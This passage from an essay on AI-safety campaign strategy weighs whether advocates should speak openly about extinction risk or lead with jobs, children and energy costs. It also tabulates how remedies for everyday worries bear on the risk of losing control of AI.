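Some campaigners think it is a mistake to lead with jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues single out the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as likely to put people off. It is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. In his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued that listeners take the risk more seriously when a speaker treats it as an ordinary, sensible concern than when the speaker seems embarrassed. He relied mainly on personal experience, which is weaker evidence than even a flawed message test.

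The polls give this view some support. 63% of Americans already see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, so most would not find a campaigner's warning about it unthinkable. The message test also took place before the industry's own leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, so a warning of extinction may sound less eccentric now.

Being open about the real concern also protects trust. Suppose a group wins support for a bill by talking about children's safety, and a newspaper then reveals that the group's founders are really worried about extinction. Opponents could say that the group had misled the public, and its supporters might agree. In September David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump ally, was already suggesting that the companies' warnings might be an "election-season psyop".

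The strongest reason, though, is that a policy has to match the danger. If an AI system could escape human control, the people writing the law need to know that the law must prevent this. A senator who thinks the bill is about homework apps might give up the testing requirement to keep the age limit.

A campaign could leave extinction out of some advertisements. It could explain the full danger to legislators, who will decide the details, and talk to voters about whatever worries them most, as long as it tells neither group anything it would be ashamed for the other to hear.

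### Whether support for other rules would reach catastrophic risk

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, urges campaigners to tie AI to economic populism and to issues rooted in people's lives. Many Democrats did so in 2026. For anyone mainly concerned with catastrophe, the difficulty is that each everyday worry has its own remedy:

| Worry | A possible remedy | Effect on the risk of losing control of AI |
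|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | A jobs guarantee or basic income | None directly |
| Children's safety | Age limits on chatbots | Little |
| Electricity bills | Making companies pay for their power | Little |
| Data centres nearby | A local moratorium | Some delay, unless companies build elsewhere |
| Dangerous models | Mandatory testing and approval before release | Direct, if the tests work |

Voters in The Argument's poll said they would support a jobs guarantee or basic income if AI caused the problems people fear. Such a programme might be wise, but it could also remove the main reason for anger at AI companies while their systems kept becoming more capable. Politicians are already finding ways to address public complaints about AI without addressing safety. In early 2026 the Trump administration had reportedly drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would pay the full cost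 of generating their data centres' power, in response to complaints about electricity bills.

Electoral pressure could make this worse. Irwin and colleagues argue that the AI policies of the next two years have to affect how people feel in their daily lives, or Democrats will lose voters' support. A smaller electricity bill meets that condition, but a test that stops a dangerous model before anyone hears of it doesn't, because people rarely give credit for preventing a harm they never saw.

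The worry may be too pessimistic about how laws are made. Once a committee is writing an AI bill because voters are angry about jobs, its members can easily add a section on testing, and 86% of the public would approve. Moratoria on data centres could also matter. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that they might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity. Some remedies also address more than one risk. For example, a law that makes developers liable for serious harm would give them a reason to prevent both suicides and cyberattacks.

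Anger about jobs and bills can therefore get AI onto the agenda, but it is unlikely to determine what goes into a bill's section on dangerous models. Few voters will read that section, so the contest over it may well get little public attention even after AI becomes a prominent issue. Much will depend on whether people who understand the catastrophic risks take part in the negotiations and have told legislators plainly what the testing is for.
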